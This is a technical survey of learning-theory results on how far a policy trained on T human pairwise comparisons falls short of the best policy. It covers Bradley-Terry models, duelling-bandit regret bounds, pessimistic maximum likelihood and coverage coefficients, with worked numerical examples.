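# How far a policy learned from T human comparisons falls short of the best policy

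## Learning a policy from comparisons, and how its shortfall is measured

In preference learning, a machine learning system learns what to do from people's judgements that one option is better than another. Its best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers tune a language model on such judgements after it has learned to predict text. Each judgement costs money, so developers want to know how well a system will perform after training on a given number of them. Theorists bound how much less reward the trained system earns than the best possible one. In most of their results, dating from 2009 to 2026, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of judgements.

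A context x is a situation that calls for a decision, and an action a is one of the available decisions. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is a response. A policy is a rule that selects an action for each context. To collect a comparison, the learner shows a person one context with two actions, a and a', and receives a binary label y, which is 1 if the person prefers a and 0 if they prefer a'. The labelling budget T is the number of comparisons the learner may collect.

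Developers use comparisons because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write down a precise loss function for what people want from a model's outputs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. In the usual procedure, as they describe it, developers first fine-tune a model on good examples, sample two responses to each prompt and ask labellers to choose. The developers then fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, to the labels. Finally, they train the policy to earn a high score, with a penalty for departing from the model they started with. (Rafailov and colleagues' own method merges the last two steps and fits the policy to the labels directly.) Work from 2024 onwards found that the penalty can speed up learning,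 but the basic theory leaves it out and studies the greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated reward in every context.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A bound on lost reward needs some assumption that connects labels to rewards. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each action has a hidden reward r(x,a), and a person prefers a to a' with probability

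P(a beats a') = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a')), where σ(w) = 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

Two actions with equal reward each win half the time. An action wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 99.3% if it is higher by 5.

One way to derive this formula is to suppose that people perceive rewards with some error. *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models* (Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier, 2022) describes a person who adds independent random noise to the reward of each action and picks the action with the larger total. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Gaussian noise gives a close relative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model. The scale of the noise also sets the unit in which these papers measure reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a policy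 falls short by 0.1, people would prefer the best action to the one it chose about 52.5% of the time.

Users of the model know that it is an approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading the model as a claim that human values are scalar or logistic. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists the factors that a single reward number has to combine, including honesty, tone, the annotator's culture and the interface the annotator used.

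### Fitting a linear reward

Most of the theory makes a further assumption, that the reward is linear:

r(x,a) = φ(x,a)ᵀθ*.

Here φ is a known feature map, which turns a context and an action into a list of d numbers, and θ* is an unknown list of d weights. For language models, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, and Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, both take φ to be a pre-trained model with its last layer removed and θ* to be the weights of a new last layer. Holding φ fixed is a simplification, since, as Zhu and colleagues point out, the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, could also keep training the features. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) still starts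 from this assumption.

Because the reward is linear in the features, a comparison depends on the two responses only through their difference vector z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a'). The probability that a wins is σ(zᵀθ*), so a label gives noisy information about zᵀθ* and nothing else about θ*. Suppose the two features are accuracy and politeness, and a is one unit more accurate and one unit less polite than a', so z = (1, −1). Labels on this pair, however many people give them, only help estimate the difference between the weights on accuracy and politeness. Estimating the weight on accuracy itself requires a second pair, such as one that differs only in accuracy.

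The learner estimates θ* by minimising the log-loss over the labelled comparisons:

L(θ) = −Σ [ y ln σ(zᵀθ) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(zᵀθ)) ].

Each label adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that θ assigns to it. If θ gives the observed winner a 90% chance, the label adds 0.105; if θ gives the winner only a 10% chance, it adds 2.303. The θ with the smallest total makes the observed labels most probable, so the procedure is maximum-likelihood estimation. It is logistic regression with difference vectors as inputs. The loss is convex, so standard algorithms find the minimum.

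Bengs and colleagues note that the sum of (y − σ(zᵀθ))z over all the data is zero at a minimum of the loss inside the allowed region. When the data holds only one pair, compared many times, this means that the fitted win probability equals the observed win rate. If a wins all of ten comparisons, the observed rate is 1, but no finite reward difference gives a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as the estimated difference grows. Theorists therefore assume a reward bound S, an upper limit on the norm of θ*, and search only among parameters within it.

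### Why only differences can be learned

If a quantity f(x) that depends only on the context is added to the reward of every action in that context, every difference r(x,a) − r(x,a') stays the same, and so does every label probability. No amount of comparison data can then distinguish the two reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues call such functions equivalent and prove that they induce the same preferences and the same best policy, even when the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. The ambiguity therefore does not harm the policy. However, a fitted score of 3 for a response to one prompt and 1 for a response to another gives no reason to think that the first response is better.

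Zhu and colleagues give a small example of the same effect with features. Take one context and two actions with feature vectors (1,1) and (1,0). Their difference is (0,1), so the first weight affects neither the comparisons nor the choice of action. To give θ* a unique value, many papers require its coordinates to sum to zero. This requirement makes most sense in the simplest case, where each action has its own coordinate and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing.

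Other ambiguities can make the policy worse. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study reward functions that fit the data equally well even when the data is unlimited, and how the remaining uncertainty affects each later use of the reward. A policy can choose badly when the choice in some other context depends on a direction that no labelled pair measures. Guarantees for fixed sets of comparisons therefore include a condition on coverage, meaning how well the labelled comparisons measure the directions needed to judge the best policy.

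### Three measures of failure

After T comparisons, the learner produces a policy π. Its loss in a context x is the reward of the best action minus the reward of π(x). Papers combine these losses into one number in different ways, and a result stated in one measure does not automatically hold in another.

Das and colleagues take the worst context:

worst-context gap = max over x of [ max over a of r(x,a) − r(x,π(x)) ].

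Zhu and colleagues instead average the same loss over contexts drawn from a fixed distribution, such as the distribution of prompts in the training data. If a policy chooses perfectly on 999 of 1,000 equally common prompts but gives up 2 units of reward on the last, its worst-context gap is 2 and its average gap is 0.002. A bound on the worst-context gap also bounds the average gap, but the worst-context gap can be much larger than a bound on the average. Both are called the "suboptimality gap" in the literature.

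*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) objects that the suboptimality gap is insensitive to finer-grained preferences between responses. A reward model that ranks the best response first has a gap of zero, even if it scrambles all the others. This seems right for a greedy policy, which uses only the top-ranked response. The objection is stronger for policies trained with a penalty for departing from a starting model, because they spread their probability over many responses in proportions that depend on the rewards of all of them.

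Cumulative regret, the older measure, adds up the learner's shortfall during data collection. It comes from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. In the duelling version that Bengs and colleagues study, the learner sees a context in each round, selects two actions and observes which one wins. The regret for a round is the average of the two actions' shortfalls against the best action, and cumulative regret is the sum over all T rounds. If the learner compares the best action with one that is a unit worse, the regret for that round is 0.5. A more lenient variant, weak regret, counts only the shortfall of the better action, which is zero in this example.

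Whether regret is the right measure depends on whether testing a bad option does harm. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts a medical trial with a test of face creams. Patients in the trial suffer if they get a poor treatment, so every round matters. A cream maker tests several formulas before selling one, and only the formula it sells matters. Buying labels for a language model is much more like testing creams, since a labeller's fee is the same whether the responses are good or bad.

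A bound on cumulative regret can be converted into a bound on the loss of a final recommendation. Bubeck and colleagues observe that a learner who receives numerical rewards from a fixed set of options can finish by recommending one at random, each with probability equal to the share of rounds in which the learner chose it. The expected loss of that recommendation is the cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds, so a regret of order √T becomes a final loss of order 1/√T. When contexts change, the argument requires them to be drawn from one distribution, and it bounds only the average gap.

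Their main theorem shows that the smaller the regret a method guarantees, the larger its final loss may be. A learner designed to keep regret low soon stops trying options that look inferior, so it gathers little evidence about whether it misjudged one of them. If only the final policy matters, the learner should keep testing those options.

### The constant κ

The slope of σ determines how much a label can reveal about the size of a reward difference. It is σ'(w) = σ(w)(1 − σ(w)), which equals 1/4 when the two rewards are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart. In the conference version of their paper, Das and colleagues define κ as the largest value of 1/σ' over all contexts, all pairs of actions and all parameters that the reward bound allows. If feature vectors have norm at most 1 and θ* has norm at most S, two rewards can differ by as much as 2S. At that extreme

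κ = 2 + e^(2S) + e^(−2S).

| Reward bound S | Largest reward difference | How often the worse action wins | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 in 8.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 in 56 | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 404 | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 22,027 | 22,028 |

The last two columns nearly agree because, when one action is far better, almost every label favors it. Only the rare label for the worse action helps the learner tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 12, and it takes about κ comparisons of the most lopsided pair to see one. The learner doesn't need that precision to choose between the two actions in the pair, but it may need it in another context, where the same feature is weighed against a different one and the better action depends on how much each is worth.

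Many bounds contain κ or its square root as a factor. When S = 5, no policy can fall short of the best policy by more than 10 units, so a bound is informative only if it is below 10. Ignoring all other constants, a bound of κ/√T falls below 10 only once T passes 4.8 million. A bound of √(κ/T) needs only about 220 comparisons.

### Where 1/√T comes from

The rate already appears with a single context and a single pair of actions. Let a be better than a' by a small amount Δ, and spend the whole budget on this pair. Because σ has slope 1/4 at zero, a wins each comparison with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4. The learner sees the win rate over T comparisons, and chance alone moves that rate by a standard error of about 1/(2√T). The signal Δ/4 equals one standard error when

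Δ = 2/√T.

The learner cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than this threshold, which is 0.02 at T = 10,000. An action with that advantage wins 5,050 of the 10,000 comparisons on average, with a standard error of 50, so in about 16% of cases it loses the majority and the learner picks the wrong action. Halving the threshold takes four times as many comparisons, so reaching 0.01 takes 40,000 and reaching 0.002 takes a million.

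Differences on either side of the threshold cause a smaller expected loss. With 10,000 comparisons, an advantage of 0.1 puts the expected win rate five standard errors above one half, and the learner errs about three times in ten million. An advantage of 0.002 leaves the learner close to guessing, but a wrong guess loses only 0.002. The expected loss is Δ times the chance of an error. It peaks at roughly 0.34/√T, when Δ is about 1.5/√T. The 1/√T rate therefore describes the loss at the worst difference for each T, and that difference shrinks as T grows. For any fixed Δ, the chance of an error eventually falls exponentially in T.

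Real problems have many contexts and d unknown weights, and the bounds for them use standard notation. A gap of O(1/√T) is at most some constant times 1/√T once T is large enough. A gap of Ω(1/√T) is at least some constant times 1/√T. Õ is like O but also hides logarithmic factors such as ln T, which is only 9.2 at T = 10,000.

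## 2009 to 2022: regret bounds for repeated comparisons

In a duelling bandit problem, the learner selects two actions in each round and sees which one wins. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) introduced the problem as a way to tune search engines. Clicks are a poor measure of a result's usefulness, because people tend to click on results near the top whether or not they are relevant. However, if an engine mixes the results of two ranking methods into one list, the clicks indicate which method the user prefers, so each query supplies one comparison. The engine should not show real users bad results while it learns from them, so Yue and Joachims measure its success by cumulative regret.

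An action in their setting is a vector w of d numbers that determines how the engine ranks documents. The learner may choose any w in a convex, bounded region. Each w has a hidden utility, and the logistic function or another smooth, symmetric curve converts the difference between two utilities into the probability that one action beats the other. Yue and Joachims assume that the utility is strictly concave, so it has a single peak. They measure regret in win probabilities. If 60% of users would prefer the best ranking to each of the two on trial, each of the two adds 0.1 (60% minus 50%) to the regret, for a total of 0.2 in that round. A round that compares the best action with itself adds no regret.

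Their algorithm keeps a current action w and compares it with a trial action at distance δ in a random direction. If the trial action wins, the algorithm moves w a small step in that direction. Otherwise it leaves w where it is. Over many rounds these steps climb towards the peak. Apart from a factor that approaches 1, the regret is at most

2Rd√T/δ + 13δLT,

where R is the radius of the region and L limits how quickly win probabilities change as w moves. The first term is large when δ is small, because a duel between two nearly identical actions says little about which way is up. The second is large when δ is large, because distant trials blur the slope and cost more. Setting δ in proportion to T^(−1/4) balances the two, and the regret is then of order T^(3/4). The average regret per round falls only as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. Under a 1/√T rate it would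 take four times as many.

Yue and Joachims obtain the same upper bound for a similar algorithm that observes the exact win probability in every round, so the slow rate does not come from using binary labels. In simulations with 50-dimensional actions, the two algorithms performed similarly. Their assumptions about the utility are weak, and stronger assumptions led to faster rates. *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studied a finite list of K actions and gave an algorithm whose regret is optimal up to a constant factor.

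### Two algorithms for linear rewards

In *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (2021), Saha pointed out that algorithms for a finite list of K actions are useless when K is very large, because they keep a table of all K² pairs and their regret grows in proportion to K. Saha instead assumed the linear reward and Bradley-Terry labels of the previous section. In each round, K feature vectors arrive at random, one for each available action, and the learner selects two of them to compare.

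Saha explains that an ordinary bandit algorithm fails here if it treats each pair as an option and a win for the first action as the reward. The pair most likely to produce a win has the best action first and the worst second, so the algorithm would settle on that pair and keep incurring regret from the worst action. Low regret requires the learner to end up comparing the best action with itself, which produces a win only half the time.

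Saha's first algorithm, MaxInP (short for "maximum informative pair"), starts with some random comparisons and then tracks how well it has measured each direction. It adds up zzᵀ over all past comparisons to form the design matrix V. The uncertainty of a pair with difference vector z is

u(z) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z).

If the learner has compared one pair n times and the pair's difference vector has length 1, the uncertainty in that direction is 1/√n. With high probability, the error in every estimated reward difference is at most η·u(z), where η is of order κ√(d ln T). The factor κ appears because, where σ is flat, a small error in a win probability leads to a large error in a reward difference.

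In each round, MaxInP discards every action that another action beats by more than this margin of error. It then selects the pair of remaining actions with the largest uncertainty.

With high probability, the best action is not discarded. Any other remaining action is estimated to be worse than the best by at most η·u, where u is the uncertainty of that pair. The estimate is off by at most another η·u, so the action's true loss is at most 2η·u. The selected pair is the most uncertain of those remaining, so the regret of the round is at most 2η times its uncertainty.

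It remains to add up the uncertainties. With a single direction they are 1, 1/√2, 1/√3 and so on, and their sum over T rounds is about 2√T. If the learner splits its comparisons equally among d perpendicular directions, each direction contributes about 2√(T/d), and the total is 2√(dT). Saha uses a general inequality which shows that, apart from logarithms, no sequence of comparisons does worse than this order. Multiplying √(dT) by η gives a regret of

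Õ(κd√T).

Bengs and colleagues reached the same rate in 2022 with an algorithm called CoLSTIM, which avoids searching over all pairs by selecting the two actions one after the other. For the first, it adds random noise to each action's estimated reward, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and takes the action with the highest total. For the second, it takes the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for the uncertainty of its comparison with the first. With 50 actions and 10 features, CoLSTIM took about 7 seconds per run to choose actions, compared with roughly 160 for MaxInP.

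Simulations do not clearly show which algorithm learns faster. MaxInP outperformed several older methods in Saha's tests, but it did only slightly better than random selection in tests by Bengs and colleagues, who had to choose their own settings because Saha had not reported the ones used.

The proofs also require far more data than the simulations used. CoLSTIM's guarantee requires a warm-up of random comparisons whose length grows with d²κ² ln T. For 10 features and the largest rewards that Bengs and colleagues allow, κ is about 57, and the warm-up takes up all T comparisons unless T exceeds roughly five million. Their simulations used a warm-up of 500 rounds.

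Even after the warm-up, the factor κ can make the bound useless. If S = 5, there are 100 features and we ignore all other constants, κd/√T falls below 10, the largest possible loss, only after about 49 billion comparisons. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) is among the later papers that removed κ from the leading term.

### How low regret can go

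Saha proved a first lower bound on regret by showing that duels are at least as hard as an ordinary bandit problem with numerical payoffs. To use a duelling algorithm on a linear bandit whose payoffs carry Gumbel noise, one can play both actions that the algorithm proposes and tell it only which payoff was larger. These comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the algorithm's guarantee carries over to the ordinary problem. A known lower bound for that problem therefore implies that regret in the duelling problem is Ω(√(dT)). Bengs and colleagues later proved a lower bound of the same order for weak regret, which counts only the better of the two actions.

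This left a factor of √d between the lower bound and what MaxInP and CoLSTIM achieve. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, closed it two years after CoLSTIM. They showed that if the feature vectors of the available actions fill the whole unit ball, every algorithm has a regret of

Ω(d√T)

for some θ*. Apart from κ and logarithms, the two algorithms therefore have the best possible rate for such large sets of actions.

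Regret can be lower when there are fewer actions to choose from. Saha gives a second algorithm that sorts comparisons into stages by their precision, as do Bengs and colleagues. The regret in both cases is of order √(dT ln K) for K actions per round, again ignoring κ and logarithms of T. With 100 features, 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.15 per round, against 1 for d√T. Li and colleagues explain that the two results are consistent because representing the unit ball takes a number of actions exponential in d. With K = 2^d, √(dT ln K) is also of order d√T.

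Asking people to pick a favourite from a longer list does not improve the worst-case rate either. Saha proves that if the label gives only the winner, the lower bound of Ω(√(dT)) holds no matter how many actions the learner shows at once.

All these lower bounds concern regret, so they do not directly limit how good the final policy can be. A learner judged only by its final policy is free to make comparisons that MaxInP avoids. MaxInP excludes the actions that look inferior in the current round, even though comparing one of them might be the best way to measure a weight that matters in other rounds.

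### From regret to a final policy

With a single context and a fixed set of actions, the random recommendation that Bubeck and colleagues describe also works for duels. The learner draws one of the 2T actions it has selected, counting repeats. If a* is the best action and a_t and a'_t are the two selected in round t, the expected loss is

r(a*) − (1/2T) Σ [r(a_t) + r(a'_t)] = R_T/T,

where R_T is the cumulative regret. A regret of Õ(κd√T) therefore gives an expected gap of Õ(κd/√T). If the regret after 10,000 comparisons is 500, the expected gap is 0.05.

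When contexts vary, storing a single action does not help, because a good answer to one prompt is usually a bad answer to the next. The learner instead stores the rule it used to select actions in each round. After T rounds, it picks one round at random and keeps that round's rule, using either the first or the second action the rule selects, with equal probability. The rule for round t depends only on earlier data, so if contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, the rule's expected loss on a new context equals its expected loss in round t. Averaging over the rounds again gives R_T/T, this time for the average gap.

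The random draw may pick an early round, when the learner knew little. Keeping the last rule instead does not carry the same guarantee, because a bound on the sum of the losses does not ensure that the last one is small. Drawing at random often adds little loss. If the loss in round t is 1/√t, the average over all rounds is about 2/√T, twice the loss in the last round. The guarantee holds only in expectation, but since losses are never negative, there is at most a 10% chance that the chosen rule has a gap more than ten times the expected one.

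### Rare contexts

A bound on the average gap only weakly limits the gap on rare prompts. Suppose a type of prompt makes up a fraction p of the distribution and the average gap is at most C/√T. Since p times the gap on this type cannot exceed the average gap, the gap on this type is at most C/(p√T). If the type makes up one in 1,000 prompts, the learner needs a million times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee for it as for the average prompt. If p is 1/T, there is about a 37% chance that the type never appears during training.

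The linear model can help the learner on rare prompts, because it can use labels from common prompts to estimate the weights that both share. This does not work for a weight that matters only on rare prompts. Suppose one feature records whether a response warns about dangerous drug combinations, and responses differ in this feature only when the prompt is about medicines. If such prompts are rare, the learner gets few labels that help it estimate this feature's weight. Its regret can still be small, because a bad estimate affects its choices only on those prompts.

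The learner in these papers cannot correct this by asking about medicines, because it cannot choose its contexts. That is realistic for a search engine, whose users decide what to search for. But developers of a language model usually have a collection of prompts before they pay for any labels, so they could send the medical prompts to labellers first. Bounds for learners that choose their contexts followed in 2024 and 2025.

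### Comparing whole trajectories

In some tasks, such as controlling a robot, a person can judge performance only after a sequence of decisions. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) studies comparisons of trajectories. A trajectory records the states a system passed through and the actions it took over H steps. In each round the learner runs two policies, and a person gives a single label for the pair of trajectories.

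The Bradley-Terry model applies as before, with a linear reward for the whole trajectory that need not be a sum over the steps. For example, a person might value a route on which the robot never visits the same place twice, and the best policy then has to remember where the robot has been.

If the learner knows how actions change the state, the regret of Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm grows as √T, in proportion to both d and H and apart from logarithms. If it has to learn this as well, the regret is

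Õ((√d + H² + N)√(dT) + √(NAHT)),

where N is the number of states and A the number of actions. Returning one of the 2T policies at random again gives a gap of order 1/√T, on average over starting states.

These rates omit κ, but the algorithm's margin of error is proportional to it. If a trajectory's features are the sum of its steps' features, the largest reward difference between two trajectories grows in proportion to their length H, and κ grows exponentially with H. If each step can add 1 to the difference, κ is about 22,000 for ten steps and about 485 million for twenty.

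Two papers replace the linear reward with general classes of functions. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2022) study single decisions in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the learner can solve least-squares regression problems as the data arrives. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) study trajectories in *Human-in-the-loop*. Their algorithm estimates how the environment behaves and then explores with policies that would do well if the uncertain parts turned out favourably. They also prove a lower bound, which indicates that the algorithm is close to optimal in the linear case.

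## 2023: guarantees from a fixed set of comparisons

The duelling learners in the previous section chose which actions to compare. Language model developers often have to use existing comparisons, such as labels on an older model's responses. If few of those labels concern something important, the developers cannot collect more. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues bounded the average gap in this setting, assuming a linear reward and Bradley-Terry labels.

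### The confidence ellipsoid

Their first result bounds the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂. Let M be the design matrix divided by T. For any parameter θ, the quantity

(θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂)

is the average squared disagreement between θ and θ̂ about the reward differences of the labelled pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true parameter θ* is among those that satisfy

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀM(θ − θ̂)) ≤ ρ, where ρ = Cκ√((d + ln(1/δ))/T)

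and C is a fixed number. These parameters form an ellipsoid around θ̂, short in the directions that many labels measure and long in the others. If a share p of the labels measures one direction and the rest measure perpendicular ones, the ellipsoid extends ρ/√p along that direction. A higher level of confidence costs little. With 100 features, going from 90% to 99% raises ρ by about 1%.

The radius comes from comparing how sharply the loss curves with how far noise can tilt it. Let D be the distance between θ̂ and θ*, measured as above. The slope of σ is at least 1/κ, so the curvature adds at least a multiple of D²/κ to the average loss between θ* and θ̂. With unlimited data the loss would be flat at θ*. With T labels it has a random tilt of order √(d/T), which can lower the loss at θ̂ by at most D√(d/T). Since θ̂ has the lowest loss of all allowed parameters, the rise cannot exceed the fall.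 Dividing both by D gives D of order κ√(d/T). (The published lemma has e^S where κ has e^(2S), but the proof yields e^(2S).)

If no label measures some direction, M has no inverse and the ellipsoid extends without limit along that direction. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues add a small number λ to each diagonal entry of M, which adds λS² under the square root in ρ. Setting λ to about κ²d/(S²T) keeps the radius at the same order.

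### Judging each policy by its worst case

Let φ̄(π) be the average feature vector of the actions that a policy π chooses. Under a parameter θ, the policy's average reward is θᵀφ̄(π). The greedy policy maximises this reward under θ̂ alone. Zhu and colleagues instead score each policy by the lowest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives it, and select the policy with the highest score. Apart from the limit on the norm of θ, the score is

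θ̂ᵀu − ρ√(uᵀM⁻¹u), where u = φ̄(π) − v.

The vector v is a fixed reference point, which can be zero. The method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, scores each policy by its estimated reward minus the margin of error. Suppose one policy has an estimated reward of 1.0 with a margin of error of 0.8, and another has 0.7 with a margin of 0.1. The pessimistic learner chooses the second policy, which scores 0.6, over the first, which scores 0.2 and which a greedy learner would choose for its higher estimate.

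The guarantee follows in a few steps. If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the chosen policy's true reward is at least its score. Its score is at least that of the best policy π*, because the learner picked the highest. The gap is therefore no larger than the amount by which the score of π* understates its true reward. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, overestimating some other policy costs nothing here. The score of π* uses a parameter at distance at most ρ from θ̂, and θ̂ is at most ρ from θ*, so

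average gap ≤ 2ρ·c, where c = √((φ̄(π*) − v)ᵀM⁻¹(φ̄(π*) − v)).

The number c, called the coverage coefficient, is large if the labels rarely measure the direction that separates the best policy from the reference point. The same bound holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers the best policy poorly.

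### An example with two features

Suppose again that the features are accuracy and politeness. In a share p of the labelled pairs, the two responses differ by one unit of accuracy and are equally polite. In the rest they differ by one unit of politeness and are equally accurate. Then M has p and 1 − p on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the best policy's responses are on average one unit more accurate than the reference point and equally polite, then

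c = 1/√p,

and the gap is at most of order κ/√(pT). Only the pT labels about accuracy help. If p is 0.01, c is 10, and the learner needs 100 times as many labels for the same guarantee as it would if every label were about accuracy. With 10,000 labels, 100 of them concern accuracy.

If the best policy is one unit better on both features, c is 10.05, and accuracy, the rarely measured feature, accounts for nearly all of it. If the best policy differs only in politeness, c is 1.005 and the shortage of accuracy labels barely affects the bound. p can be small just because developers pick prompts at random. Papers from 2024 and 2025 analyse this problem.

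This bound is not really better than the bounds from regret, even though it has √d where they have d, because the coefficient c can contribute another √d. If the labels split evenly among d perpendicular directions, each direction gets 1/d of them. For a best policy at distance 1 from the reference point, c is then √d, and the bound becomes κd/√T up to constants, the same rate as for a random recommendation from MaxInP. With 100 features, S = 1, C = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound drops below 2, the largest possible loss, after about 930,000 comparisons.

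### The reference vector

Labels depend only on differences between feature vectors, so comparisons may leave some reward weights unmeasured. Zhu and colleagues return to their example of two actions with features (1,1) and (1,0), where no comparison measures the first weight. If v is zero and the action with features (1,1) is the best, c is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ shrinks toward zero, even though the first weight does not affect which action is better. If v is instead (1,0), the features of the other action, the first coordinate cancels and c is at most 1.

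Subtracting v shifts every policy's reward under a given θ by the same amount, so it leaves the greedy policy unchanged, but it can change the pessimistic policy because the worst θ for a policy depends on what the policy is compared with. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

A natural alternative is the average feature vector of an existing policy. That policy then scores zero, so the learner selects a policy that scores at least zero. If θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the new policy is at least as good as the existing one, however few labels there are.

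### Where the greedy policy fails

Zhu and colleagues built a problem with one context and four actions to show that the greedy policy can fail on data that the pessimistic policy learns from. The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The best action is a4. Of the T labels, T − 1 compare a1 with a2 and measure the second weight. The remaining label compares a2 with a3 and is the only evidence about the first weight. Since a2 is worse than a3 by 1, it wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When a2 wins, the estimate of the first weight is positive, so the greedy policy picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1. More labels on a1 and a2 cannot correct this mistake. As T grows, the expected gap of the greedy policy approaches 0.27.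 Zhu and colleagues use more conservative estimates to prove a gap of at least 0.1 once T exceeds 500, though they state the theorem for every T above 1.

The pessimistic learner takes v = 0, so a3 scores zero. The ellipsoid extends ρ√T along the first weight, and this length does not shrink as T grows. The ellipsoid therefore always contains parameters that make a1 and a2 worse than a3, so the learner avoids both. It picks a3 at first, which loses only 0.1, and switches to a4 once the margin of error on the second weight falls below 0.1. The best action differs from a3 only in the second feature, which nearly all labels measure, so c is √(T/(T − 1)), which is very close to 1.

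Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The estimate converged in the distance that M defines, but the greedy policy did not improve, while the pessimistic policy's gap shrank. Getting this result with so few comparisons requires a much smaller radius than the theory prescribes. For this problem κ is about 288, and with the prescribed radius, C = 1 and 95% confidence, the pessimistic learner would keep choosing a3 until T reached about 50 million.

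They connect the failure with reward overoptimisation, in which a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as the policy trains on a fitted reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had reported this effect in 2022.

The counterexample depends on holding the number of labels on a2 and a3 at one while T grows. If those labels made up any fixed share of the data, the greedy policy would eventually succeed too. For such data, pessimism changes what the bound depends on but not its 1/√T rate. The greedy policy π̂ has at least as high an estimated value as π* under θ̂, so its true loss is at most the error in the estimated difference between the two policies. That error is at most ρ times the uncertainty of φ̄(π*) − φ̄(π̂). Because π̂ depends on the estimation errors, a guarantee for the greedy policy needs good coverage of every policy that could turn out to be π̂, whereas a guarantee for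 the pessimistic policy needs good coverage of only the best policy.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves bounds with the same contrast for more general reward functions. It measures the coverage of a policy π by the average of 1/π_ref(π(x)|x) over contexts, where π_ref is the policy that produced the data. If π_ref gives the best response a probability of one in a thousand in every context, the coverage of the best policy is 1,000. The paper also points out that pessimism is difficult in practice because it requires the probabilities that π_ref assigns and, if no function in the learner's class equals the true reward, an upper limit on the resulting error. A worst-case limit always exists, but it can be too crude to help when the class is only slightly wrong.

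### A lower bound for fixed data

No method can improve on the pessimistic bound in its dependence on d, T and coverage. For any Λ ≥ 2 and a large enough T, Zhu and colleagues construct a set of problems with c ≤ Λ and show that every method has an average gap of at least a constant times

Λ√(d/T)

on one of them.

Their problems have d/3 equally common contexts, each with three actions. In every context, nearly all labels compare a2 with a3, and only a share 2/Λ² compares a1 with a3. Action a1 is better than a2 by a small amount Δ in some contexts and worse by Δ in others. Each context therefore receives 6T/(dΛ²) labels on a1. As with a single pair, a learner cannot reliably detect differences much smaller than 1 over the square root of that number. If Δ is of order Λ√(d/T), every method picks the wrong action in a constant fraction of the contexts and loses Δ in each of them.

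The lower bound does not contain κ. Its construction uses only rewards close to zero, where labels are most informative, so it does not settle whether the factor κ in the upper bound is necessary.

### Rankings of several responses

Labellers for InstructGPT ranked several responses to each prompt. Zhu and colleagues model a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best of K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a response is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. This is the Plackett-Luce model, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when K = 2. If three responses have rewards 1, 0 and 0, the response with reward 1 is ranked first with probability e/(e + 2), or about 58%, and each of the two rankings that start with it has a probability of about 29%.

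The learner can maximise the likelihood of the whole rankings, or it can break each ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Combined with pessimism, both methods have a gap of order √(d/T) for fixed K, where T now counts rankings. The proven bound for whole rankings is worse by a factor of K², but Zhu and colleagues think their analysis of that case is loose. They note that with enough data, the estimate from whole rankings has a smaller variance than the estimate from pairs.

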